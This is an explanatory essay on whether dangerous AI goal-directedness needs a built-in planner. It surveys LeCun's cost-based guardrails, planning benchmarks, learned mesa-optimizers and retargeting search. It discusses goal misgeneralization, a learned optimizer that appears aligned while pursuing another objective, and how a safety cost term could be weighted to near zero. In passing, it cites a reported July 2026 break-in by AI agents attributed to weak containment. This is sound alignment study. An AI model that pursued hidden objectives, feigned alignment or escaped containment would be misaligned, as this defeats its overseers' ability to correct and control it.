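# Does dangerous goal-directedness require an explicit planning module?

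## The question and the terms it needs

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to bring about a certain outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. It matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because a capable system that steers persistently towards an outcome nobody wanted is harder to stop than one that merely makes mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether such a system needs a planning module, a separate part that designers build in to generate and compare courses of action. Chess programs and satellite navigation usually have one. Designers don't build one into large language models, which are neural networks, large collections of numerical weights that training adjusts until the network predicts text well.

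If dangerous goal-directedness requires a planning module, an inspector could rule it out by reading the code and confirming that the system has no such module. Otherwise, finding no module would prove little about whether the system is dangerous.

### The argument in four premises

The reassuring argument runs as follows.

1. To do deliberate harm on a large scale, an AI system must pursue goals over many steps.
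2. To pursue goals over many steps, it must work out future consequences.
3. To work out future consequences, it needs a planning module.
4. A given system, such as a language model, has no planning module.

Therefore that system is not dangerous in this way.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is the least disputed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) calls excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI that uses unsafe or unethical means towards a longer-term goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes a closely related worry that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans and turn against people if their goals are even slightly wrong.

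Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest to accepting premises 2 to 4. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn models of how the world works and plan actions to fulfil an objective. According to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*, he holds that language models cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions. This claim is mainly about how intelligent language models can become, and it supports a conclusion about danger only if premise 1 is added.

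A second group accepts premise 2 but denies premise 3, arguing that training can produce a network that searches even though nobody programmed it to. Evan Hubinger, who holds this view, has said, with much uncertainty, that optimization still seems necessary for abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Hubinger was replying to Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), which denies premise 2. Barnett argues that a system that matches situations to learned responses could become highly competent and still work toward the wrong outcome, but allows that some of those responses may themselves involve search.

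The fourth view is based on what a system can do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), for instance, defines the pursuit of an unintended goal without assuming any particular internal structure. If a system without a planning module demonstrably pursues outcomes over many steps, at least one of premises 2 and 3 is false, and people who take this view need not decide which.

Premises 3 and 4 are also hard to defend using the same sense of "planning module". If the term means a part that designers built, premise 4 is easy to check for a language model, but premise 3 becomes a strong claim about what training can never produce. If the term includes any planning a network may have learned, premise 3 is close to true by definition, but premise 4 becomes a claim about billions of weights, which can't be checked by reading the code. Premise 2 is similarly unclear about when the working out happens.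 It may happen during training and leave only its results behind. This is called amortised planning, and one example is a chess network that learns to imitate the moves chosen by a program that searches.

### Policies, horizons and goals

A policy is the rule that maps a system's situation to its next action. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A lookup table and an elaborate planner can have the same policy, so the notation does not specify how the system produces the action.

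The horizon is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between an action and the outcome it serves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grid mazes and stopped each attempt at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. The model made a smaller share of optimal moves as the distance to the goal grew, so a system may pursue an outcome well when it is five steps away but badly when it is twenty steps away.

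Planning means choosing an action by working out what would result from it and from later actions. Search is one way to plan, in which a system generates several candidate actions or plans and keeps the one that scores best. Both use a world model, which is whatever in a system lets it predict the results of an action. A system can have a world model without using it to plan.

Measuring goal-directedness is awkward because failure may come from inability. Everitt and colleagues correct for this by comparing a system's score with the score it would get by using its abilities in full:

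GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

Suppose random play earns 10 points and full use of a system's abilities would earn 20. If the system earns 18, its goal-directedness is 0.8. A weak system that uses all its abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it performs poorly. The formula needs a stated goal, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) doubts that observers can determine a system's goal objectively. A mouse running towards cheese may be after that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its path through one maze is consistent with all three.

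Psychologists often use "goal-directed" more narrowly. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), quoted in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, distinguishes habits, which are controlled by preceding stimuli, from goal-directed behaviour, which is controlled by its consequences. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition in this narrower sense, but it can be tested in the broader, outcome-based sense.

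"Dangerous" here means robustly pursuing outcomes nobody wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, distinguishes two ways a trained system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. The system may lose its abilities, or it may keep them and pursue the wrong goal. Only the second kind of failure is dangerous in this sense. The definition excludes accidents such as the congestion caused when a route planner gives many drivers the same advice, an example from the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*. It also excludes misuse, where a person supplies the harmful goal. Accidents and misuse can both be severe, but neither depends on the four premises.

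### Ten junctions and a blocked corridor

Suppose a cart must cross a warehouse by the shortest route. It starts at a single junction, passes through nine rows of three junctions each, and finishes at a loading bay. Every junction has three exits. In the last row all three lead to the bay, and everywhere else each leads to a different junction in the next row. The cart chooses among three exits at each of ten junctions, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, although the warehouse has only 28 junctions and 84 corridors.

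Four guides could steer the cart. A search program with a map adds up the length of every route and picks the shortest. A better program that works backwards from the bay needs only 84 sums, but it is still planning. A stored table lists the best exit at each of the 28 junctions, which someone found by running the search once. A network trained on thousands of examples of good deliveries outputs an exit at each junction. A person carries a written list of ten turns.

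On an ordinary day all four take the same route. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, calls this behavioural underdetermination, meaning that a turn at a junction is compatible with deliberation, a cached response or a local rule. Moving the cart to a different junction does not distinguish the program from the table either, because the table has an entry for every junction. The table is goal-directed to a modest degree because it brings the cart to the bay from 28 starting points, even though it works nothing out on the way.

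Now a fallen crate closes one corridor on the usual route, between the sixth and seventh rows, which cuts off 6,561 routes and leaves 52,488. Once its map shows the closure, the search program picks the best remaining route. Without that update, the program steers the cart into the crate, as the table does. An extra column of second-best exits would let the table handle this closure, but 84 corridors can be open or closed in 2⁸⁴ patterns, about 2 × 10²⁵, which is too many to list an answer for each. The person's list fails at the seventh line. Someone who knows the building writes a new list, but a stranger has to explore. Even if the network's input includes the closure, we can't tell from its record on ordinary days what it will do, because that depends on what it learned.

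The blocked corridor shows which guides can adjust to a change that nobody prepared them for. Getting past the crate doesn't prove that a guide plans, because any open exit in this warehouse eventually leads to the bay, so the rule "if an exit is blocked, take another" is enough. A stricter test closes all three exits of a junction in the eighth row and announces the closure at the start. A guide that works out consequences avoids that junction while the cart is still in the seventh row, whereas the local rule can take the cart into the dead end. Psychologists use related tests to find out when people choose by predicted consequences.

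*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives an earlier version of the contrast, using noughts and crosses. A program that searches possible moves and replies plays exactly like a complete lookup table until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone.

Experiments on real networks give a less clear result. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. One network, trained only on shortest paths, found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The researchers then replaced some of its turns with other legal turns chosen at random. Its routes were valid 99% of the time with no turns replaced, 69% with 1% replaced, and 8% with 10% replaced.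 A network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced. The researchers concluded that none of their networks had recovered the street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful map inside the random-wanderings network. Its failures came mostly from losing track of its position on that map. The shortest-path network's map was poor, with position reliably decodable at 12.7% of intersections, compared with 99.6% in the random-wanderings network. Failure on a detour was good evidence that both networks were fragile, but it was a poor guide to the cause in the random-wanderings network.

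### Five arrangements inside the system

At least five arrangements could lie behind behaviour that reaches a distant outcome.

- Designers may have built in a planner. They can point to it, log the options it generates and switch it off.
- Training may have produced a planning circuit in one identifiable part of the network. Researchers who find it may be able to disable it and leave most other abilities intact.
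- Training may have spread the planning through the network, mixed in with computations that do other work. There is then no part to remove.
- The system may write a plan as text and read it back later. A language model's plan can sit in its reasoning, its notes or a task list held by a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns.
- There may be no planning at all when the system acts. Stored responses or local rules do the work, even if planning during training produced them.

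Reading the source code can rule out a built-in planner, but it cannot show which of the other arrangements training has produced. These arrangements can also occur together, as when an agent writes a plan and then carries out each step by habit.

### Planning without pursuit

Shah uses Google Maps to show that the ability to plan does not imply goal-directedness. The program finds a route, and a person drives it. If the driver stops for lunch or closes the app, the program does nothing to get the car to its destination. Shah describes search as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for goal-directedness. Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* suggests using this distinction by having one service make plans and another execute them, each within a bounded task.

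A critic of the example replied that Google Maps works only within a model it was given. A general system that builds its own model of the world could find that acquiring resources helps with almost any plan. And if people follow plans they do not understand, they in effect become an extension of the planner. These are good reasons to doubt that separating planning from execution would keep a very capable system safe, but they do not show that a system that plans must also pursue goals. In the four-premise argument, a planning module is necessary for danger but not sufficient, so Google Maps does not refute it. The example does show that researchers who find planning inside a network still need further evidence that the network pursues anything.

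### What probes and interventions can show

To learn how a trained network chooses, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They train small models, called probes, to extract particular information from those numbers. If a probe recovers the cart's eighth turn while the cart is still at the third junction, the activations contain information about that turn, but the network may not use it, and the information need not result from planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future outputs a probe could easily predict. A failed probe is also weak evidence because, as Sion points out, it shows only what that particular probe could not detect.

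In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi network's internal representation of its position to match a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 200 test scenes, the network then made the right move for the false position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers inserted random intersections. This is strong evidence that the network uses its map. The two methods can give different results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the open language models tested carry information suited to planning at a line break, but what they write next depends on the last word before the break.

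An intervention supports conclusions only about the inputs tested, and only if the edit changed little besides its target. Showing that a network uses some information also doesn't show that it plans. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network contains a "goal compass", an internal representation of the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. A network can follow a compass bearing toward a goal over many steps without comparing routes.

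## The case that a built-in planner is needed

Yann LeCun made the fullest case for building a planner into AI systems in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper on how an agent could choose actions by predicting their results. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, came to a related view by testing language models. He holds that they can suggest plans but need something else to check them.

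### Six modules and one planning step

LeCun's agent has six modules.

- Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world, keeping what matters for the task.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions.
- The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. Designers fix one half of it, the intrinsic cost, and training cannot change that half. The other half, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
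- The actor proposes series of actions and carries out the chosen one.
- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand, for instance by changing how much each part of the cost counts.

The actor, the world model and the cost module together form a planning module. Suppose that perception supplies the current state s₀ and the actor proposes k actions, a₀ to aₖ₋₁. The world model predicts each state from the one before it, and the cost module scores every predicted state. The agent then chooses

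(a₀, …, aₖ₋₁)* = argmin [C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₖ)], where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

The agent chooses the action sequence with the lowest total predicted cost. It carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this model-predictive control. LeCun's main change is that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

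Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost and improve a plan through many small adjustments. When the actions are separate options, such as left or right, it can use tree search or a similar method.

Events are harder to predict the further ahead they are. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. A model can predict exact hand movements only a moment ahead, but it can predict much earlier that the cook will mix the batter, pour it and flip the crêpe. LeCun therefore wants agents to plan at several levels. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he used the example of a trip from New York University to Paris. The top level's goal is to reduce the distance to Paris, and its plan is to get to an airport. Getting to the airport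 then becomes the goal of the level below, whose plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi.

The agent doesn't have to plan every action. In what LeCun calls Mode-1, a policy module maps the perceived state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. The module can learn this by imitating the planner's choices, which is called amortised planning, or by imitating an expert teacher. LeCun includes this mode because planning ties up the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan for only one complex task at a time.

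An agent of this kind could finish a long, familiar task without using its planner. If premise 2 means that the working out has to happen during the task, then LeCun's own design counts against it.

### Limits written into the cost

LeCun argues that the same design makes a system controllable. In the Harvard lecture he divided the agent's cost function into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to keep the system safe. The guardrails apply to every state along the predicted path and at every level of planning. A language model's developers train it on examples of good behaviour and hope it behaves well elsewhere. LeCun's agent would check each plan against the guardrails before acting, even in situations that no training example covered.

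Suppose the warehouse cart's route gets a penalty of 1 for each metre and 50 for passing close to a worker. A 40-metre route that passes a worker has a total penalty of 90, and a 60-metre route around the worker has a penalty of 60, so the cart goes around without anyone having written a rule for that corridor.

If the 60-metre route closes and the next detour is 100 metres long, the cart will pass the worker, because 90 is less than 100. The designers could raise the penalty to 1,000, but no penalty helps if the world model fails to predict that the worker will step into the corridor, since the predicted penalty is then zero.

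The fixed terms in the 2022 design have a further weakness. LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, but the configurator sets the weight of each term in it and could effectively disable a safety term by setting its weight near zero. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator as an open question. Designers would also have to define something like "do not hurt people" in terms of states that the system has learned to represent, and a system can satisfy a badly written definition while hurting someone.

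LeCun sees an advantage in giving an agent an objective, because the agent can then adapt when conditions change, whereas a pre-programmed behaviour may fail. That adaptability is close to the definition of goal-directedness, and it would help an agent pursue a mistaken objective just as well. His architecture might make an agent easier to control if designers specify the objective correctly, but the planner makes the agent more dangerous if they don't.

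### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument against language models concerns the way they write. A language model produces one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. In LeCun's 2024 version, e is the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign. If he is right, a language model could never carry out a long plan, because an early error would ruin everything after it.

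The formula assumes that errors are independent. By September 2025 LeCun's slides included that condition, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. If a model instead makes two errors per hundred tokens on half of all questions and none on the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but its chance of getting a 1,000-token answer right is about 0.5. Real errors plausibly cluster this way, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to make repeated errors.

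The formula also assumes that an answer can't recover once it has gone wrong. A model that reasons in text can notice a mistake and retract it before giving its final answer. If it corrects 95% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, and the chance of success at 1,000 tokens rises to about 0.61. That chance still falls as the answer gets longer, to about 0.007 at 10,000 tokens. So the difficulty LeCun describes is real for long tasks, and how serious it is depends on how well a system detects its own errors. The system also has to detect them in time, since an agent can retract a sentence more easily than it can restore a deleted file.

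LeCun also objected that a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. One way around this limit is to have the model write out more reasoning, because each extra token adds computation. Kambhampati, who makes the same objection, replies that step-by-step prompting in effect changes the problem the model has to solve.

### Candidate plans and outside checkers

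Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, distinguish knowing about plans from making one that works. A language model can list what a wedding involves, but an executable plan must also account for interference between steps. They argue that many reports of planning ability came from tasks where such interference hardly mattered or where a human quietly resolved it.

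The proposed system, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of outside critics tests it. The critics include programs that simulate each action using a formal model of the task. If the plan fails, the critics' comments go back to the language model, which tries again. Any plan that passes sound critics is guaranteed to be correct according to that formal model, but the language model may never propose such a plan. The language model can also help people write the formal model.

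This arrangement is a search in which a learned generator proposes candidates and a built-in checker tests them. An inspector could find the checker in the scaffold, although the model's own weights and code don't contain one.

Kambhampati and colleagues insist on an outside checker because of experiments on self-criticism. In one, they asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to colour graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was poor at finding colourings and no better at judging them. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. A 95% correction rate would be unrealistic for a model like that.

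### From PlanBench to the planning competition

Much of the early evidence came from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests of planning and reasoning about change. Its main domain was Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests.

Kambhampati and colleagues later reported tests of several models on 600 Blocksworld problems. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210, GPT-4o solved 213 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, solved 356. The researchers then created a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which kept the same logic but replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading words. GPT-4 solved one problem, and the other two solved none. Changing the names would not affect a conventional planner, so the researchers concluded, reasonably for the models of the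 time, that the models were mostly retrieving plans that resembled ones in their training data.

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, in five domains. It found that the models were promising but still needed conventional tools to produce consistent results.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) soon reported a different result from a harder comparison, which used 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, whereas PlanBench used at most five. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every finished plan without giving feedback. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. In the disguised version, random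 strings replaced all the names.

| System | Type | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | conventional planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | conventional planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | language model | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
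| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |

LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, and the other two planners won tracks of the 2023 competition. GPT-5 matched LAMA with normal names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 Google model added in a revision, beat all three planners.

Disguising the names still lowered the score of every language model that had solved anything, so familiar words do help. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the puzzle from its structure in four of the eight domains, and memory may have helped it there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with the names disguised, so retrieving familiar plans is a poor explanation for that result.

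The models' reasoning also bears on the objection about fixed computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for scheduling a lift. If each step had an independent 1% chance of an uncorrected error (e = 0.01 in LeCun's formula), a plan that long would be valid about three times in 100 million. One success doesn't establish how often GPT-5 could repeat it, but it shows that the formula with this error rate badly misdescribes the model on this kind of task.

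Conventional planners still have some advantages over language models. In Rovers, one of the eight domains, the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Conventional planners typically need seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. They are also much better at finding the shortest plan, which the comparison did not require.

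Some researchers still hold the older view. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls the planning ability of language models contested, though much of the evidence it cites for persistent failure concerns models from 2023 and 2024. *SokoBench* (2026) tested reasoning models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, both alone and in a version of LLM-Modulo where the model only translated the puzzle into a formal description for a conventional planner to solve. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that using language models merely as translators wastes their abilities.

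Their practical advice to use an outside checker still holds after the new results, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems and a checker would have caught any invalid plan before anyone acted on it. But models without a built-in planner now produce long, valid plans for unfamiliar problems, which contradicts their claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. This is also strong evidence against premise 3 if "planning module" means a part that designers built. We can't tell from the scores how much of the planning happens in the written reasoning and how much in the network's activations.

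### What LeCun says in 2026

LeCun claims that language models cannot plan, that they are a dead end, and that AI will not wipe out humanity. These claims need separate evidence.

LeCun's claim about planning has become narrower. Dawid and LeCun (2023) wrote in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that current machine-learning systems in general "cannot reason or plan". In 2024 LeCun listed mathematics among the things language models were not good for. 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that, at a discussion in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. According to a Chinese account of the same event, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said AI can prove theorems but lacks a reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world. The planning-competition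 results contradict his broad claim but do not bear on the one about the physical world.

LeCun calls language models a dead end as a route to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them useful and good with sequences of symbols. A language model could plan well in text and still be a dead end in this sense. The competition problems came with a complete description of what every action does, so they tested whether a language model could use a world model that someone else had written. LeCun's complaint is that language models don't learn an adequate world model from text.

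One of his arguments for this compares how much data children and language models take in. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model had through text. In the 2025 slides that PPC Land described, the two figures were nearly equal, at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. The child's data are still of a different kind, but the argument from volume is now much weaker.

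Text may also teach more about consequences than LeCun allows. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that training text is full of actions and their results, so a language model may learn an implicit world model by learning to predict the next word. Zhu adds that a system can learn a policy without explicitly modelling the world, though to act well it often has to capture some of the world's workings implicitly. Failing to find a separate world-model module is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot predict consequences.

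LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about human extinction (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that progress will be gradual across many fields. He also said that proper safety standards would make AI development safer than building jet aircraft, and he blames the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents on badly designed containment. None of these reasons depends on whether a system contains a planning module. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which seems to conflict with his earlier slides, where he called such models uncontrollable and wanted safety by design instead of by fine-tuning.

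LeCun has not combined these claims into the four-premise argument, and on one point he nearly reverses it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his warning that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". In the 2024 lecture he also said that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain and that people should welcome it. He envisions machines with planners and expects the guardrails in their cost functions to keep them safe.

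## The case that search is needed but can be learned

Language models with no built-in planner can produce long, valid plans, so training may have given them a way to plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explained how training could produce a learned optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer. They assumed that a system that searches will tend to have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Hubinger later suggested, tentatively, that dangerous abilities do require search. This view is consistent with premise 2, and the 2019 argument gives the reason to deny premise 3.

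### A definition about the inside

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented" inside it. The definition concerns the algorithm that a system runs, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle only because a person searched through possible designs, and the cap is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself. In the warehouse, the search program is an optimizer and the table of best exits is not, although both bring the cart to the bay. Google Maps also meets the definition, although it does not pursue anything.

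Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well on an objective the designers chose. If training produces a network that also searches, there are two optimizers, and their objectives may differ. Hubinger and colleagues define a learned optimizer as the whole network running a search algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it.

### From noughts and crosses to Go

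Finding a good policy takes computation, which can happen during training or while the network is running. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares, each with three possible states, so it has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and a few simple rules give perfect play. Training can find those rules, so the network never has to look ahead. A Go board has 361 points and up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, about 10¹⁷², so most games soon reach a position that never came up in training. In 2019 the best programs for Go and chess combined a hand-written tree search with a trained network. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without the hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well.

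They made the argument more precise with a small model. It measures work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Choosing one of the cart's 59,049 routes takes about 16 bits. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total and has to cover N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend f(x) of those bits on building a search procedure, which then contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation receives

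(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. As N grows, the first term shrinks, because more situations share the same training. The second term stays the same. A search procedure is therefore worth building when x is greater than f(x)/N.

Suppose that P is 10,000 bits, and that a search procedure uses 4,000 of them and supplies 16 bits for each floor plan. With ten warehouse floor plans, stored rules alone supply 1,000 bits for each, far more than the cart needs. With 1,000 floor plans, they supply only 10 bits each, which narrows 59,049 routes to about 58. Adding the search procedure leaves 6 bits of stored rules for each floor plan but raises the total to 22, enough to pick the best route.

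Real situations overlap, so the assumption that each one needs a completely different policy is doubtful. A rule such as "if an exit is blocked, take another" helps in every warehouse but has to be learned only once. Barnett may therefore still be right that learned responses could be enough.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a search procedure can be described briefly. A procedure that solves any maze is short, while directions through a long maze must list every turn. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

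Having to predict people could also favour learned search, because a network may need to model how they choose and could reuse that machinery for its own choices. Memory helps too, because a network that saves intermediate results can continue a longer computation. Language models now meet both conditions, since they learn from human writing and their scaffolds can store notes. Learned search would be less likely if the tasks were narrow, or if the system had a built-in search program that left less work for a learned one. If that is right, the planner LeCun wants to build in would make the network less likely to learn a second one by itself.

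### Whether training would pay for search

The argument from compactness is weaker for networks trained in the usual way, by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the network's errors. Designers fix the network's size and the amount of computation it performs per token before training, so a short program has little advantage, and any computation used to compare options is unavailable for applying better rules. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this, expecting that pressure to save running time would favour rules worked out during training. They thought most networks of 2019 were bundles of such rules.

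*Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, adds reasons specific to transformers, which run a fixed number of steps per token (a point LeCun also raised) and have separate weights in each layer. A search that scores options ten times in a row would need ten separately learned copies of its scoring procedure, so it would no longer be compact. Written reasoning eases both limits because the model runs the same layers again for every new token.

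A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans or a million, but then most of the work is deciding which plans to generate.

Wentworth replied that a search process can generate its own shortcuts, so it does not have to guess and check. In a maze, for example, it can first ignore the walls, which makes the problem trivial, and then use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which passages to try first. The same shortcut works for any starting point and destination. *Searching for Search* likewise notes that people rarely list complete solutions and score them. Someone planning a long trip can start from the fact that almost any plan will include a flight, whatever the destination.

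In this broader sense, search is any general method for solving a wide range of problems. The claim that very capable systems search in this sense is more plausible than the claim that they enumerate plans, but it is also harder to test, because researchers can no longer look for a list of scored candidates. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "search" means, but the part that matters for safety is whether a network has one general method that accepts different goals or many methods that each serve a particular goal.

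### Replacing the target

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, a system that learned the second objective will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. They call making the learned objective match the training objective inner alignment, as distinct from outer alignment, which is making the training objective match what people want. They worry most about a system capable enough to behave as if it had the intended objective while it pursues another.

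If the learned objective sits in one readable place, people could inspect it before they use the system. In "Just Retarget the Search", Wentworth proposes replacing it. Researchers would look among the AI's internal concepts for a suitable target, such as what the user intends, then find the search process and point it at that concept. This would solve inner alignment by setting the objective directly, but someone would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

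The proposal assumes that the AI has concepts close enough to the ones people need, and that it has a search process whose target can be changed. Wentworth suggests that if either assumption fails, the system might not be very dangerous, for instance because dangerous intelligence may require a retargetable search. That reassurance depends on a version of premise 2, because if premise 2 is false, a dangerous system might have no search process to retarget.

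Another commenter doubted that a good search process would work equally well for a new goal. The chess program Stockfish searches using specialised methods for judging which side is likely to win. If its goal became to have as many pawns as possible, those methods would be of little use, and someone would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth expects more general systems to rely on shortcuts that suit an environment and serve many goals within it. As evidence, he notes that people take on unfamiliar tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. This is good evidence that a general method can exist, but it does not show that gradient descent would produce one.

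Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) keeps retargeting as the aim and treats working out how minds form concepts as the main obstacle. One commenter doubted that an AI would have natural counterparts of concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work.

### Looking for the objective in real networks

The clearest case of a learned optimizer so far is a small network that plays Sokoban. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located its planning process and what they consider its learned value function, which rates possible moves. Each step reduced the training reward by 0.1, but the learned values do not reflect a plan's length. The network still tends to choose short paths, because it extends its plans a few squares at a time and usually chooses the first path that connects a box with its target. Someone who inspected only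 the values would miss that preference, so even here part of the objective lies in how the search runs.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried something close to retargeting. They used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay near the top-right corner. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

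The maze network also had no single goal to read. It went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The editing experiment is good evidence that the network's goal can be partly replaced, but it does not show that the network compares routes.

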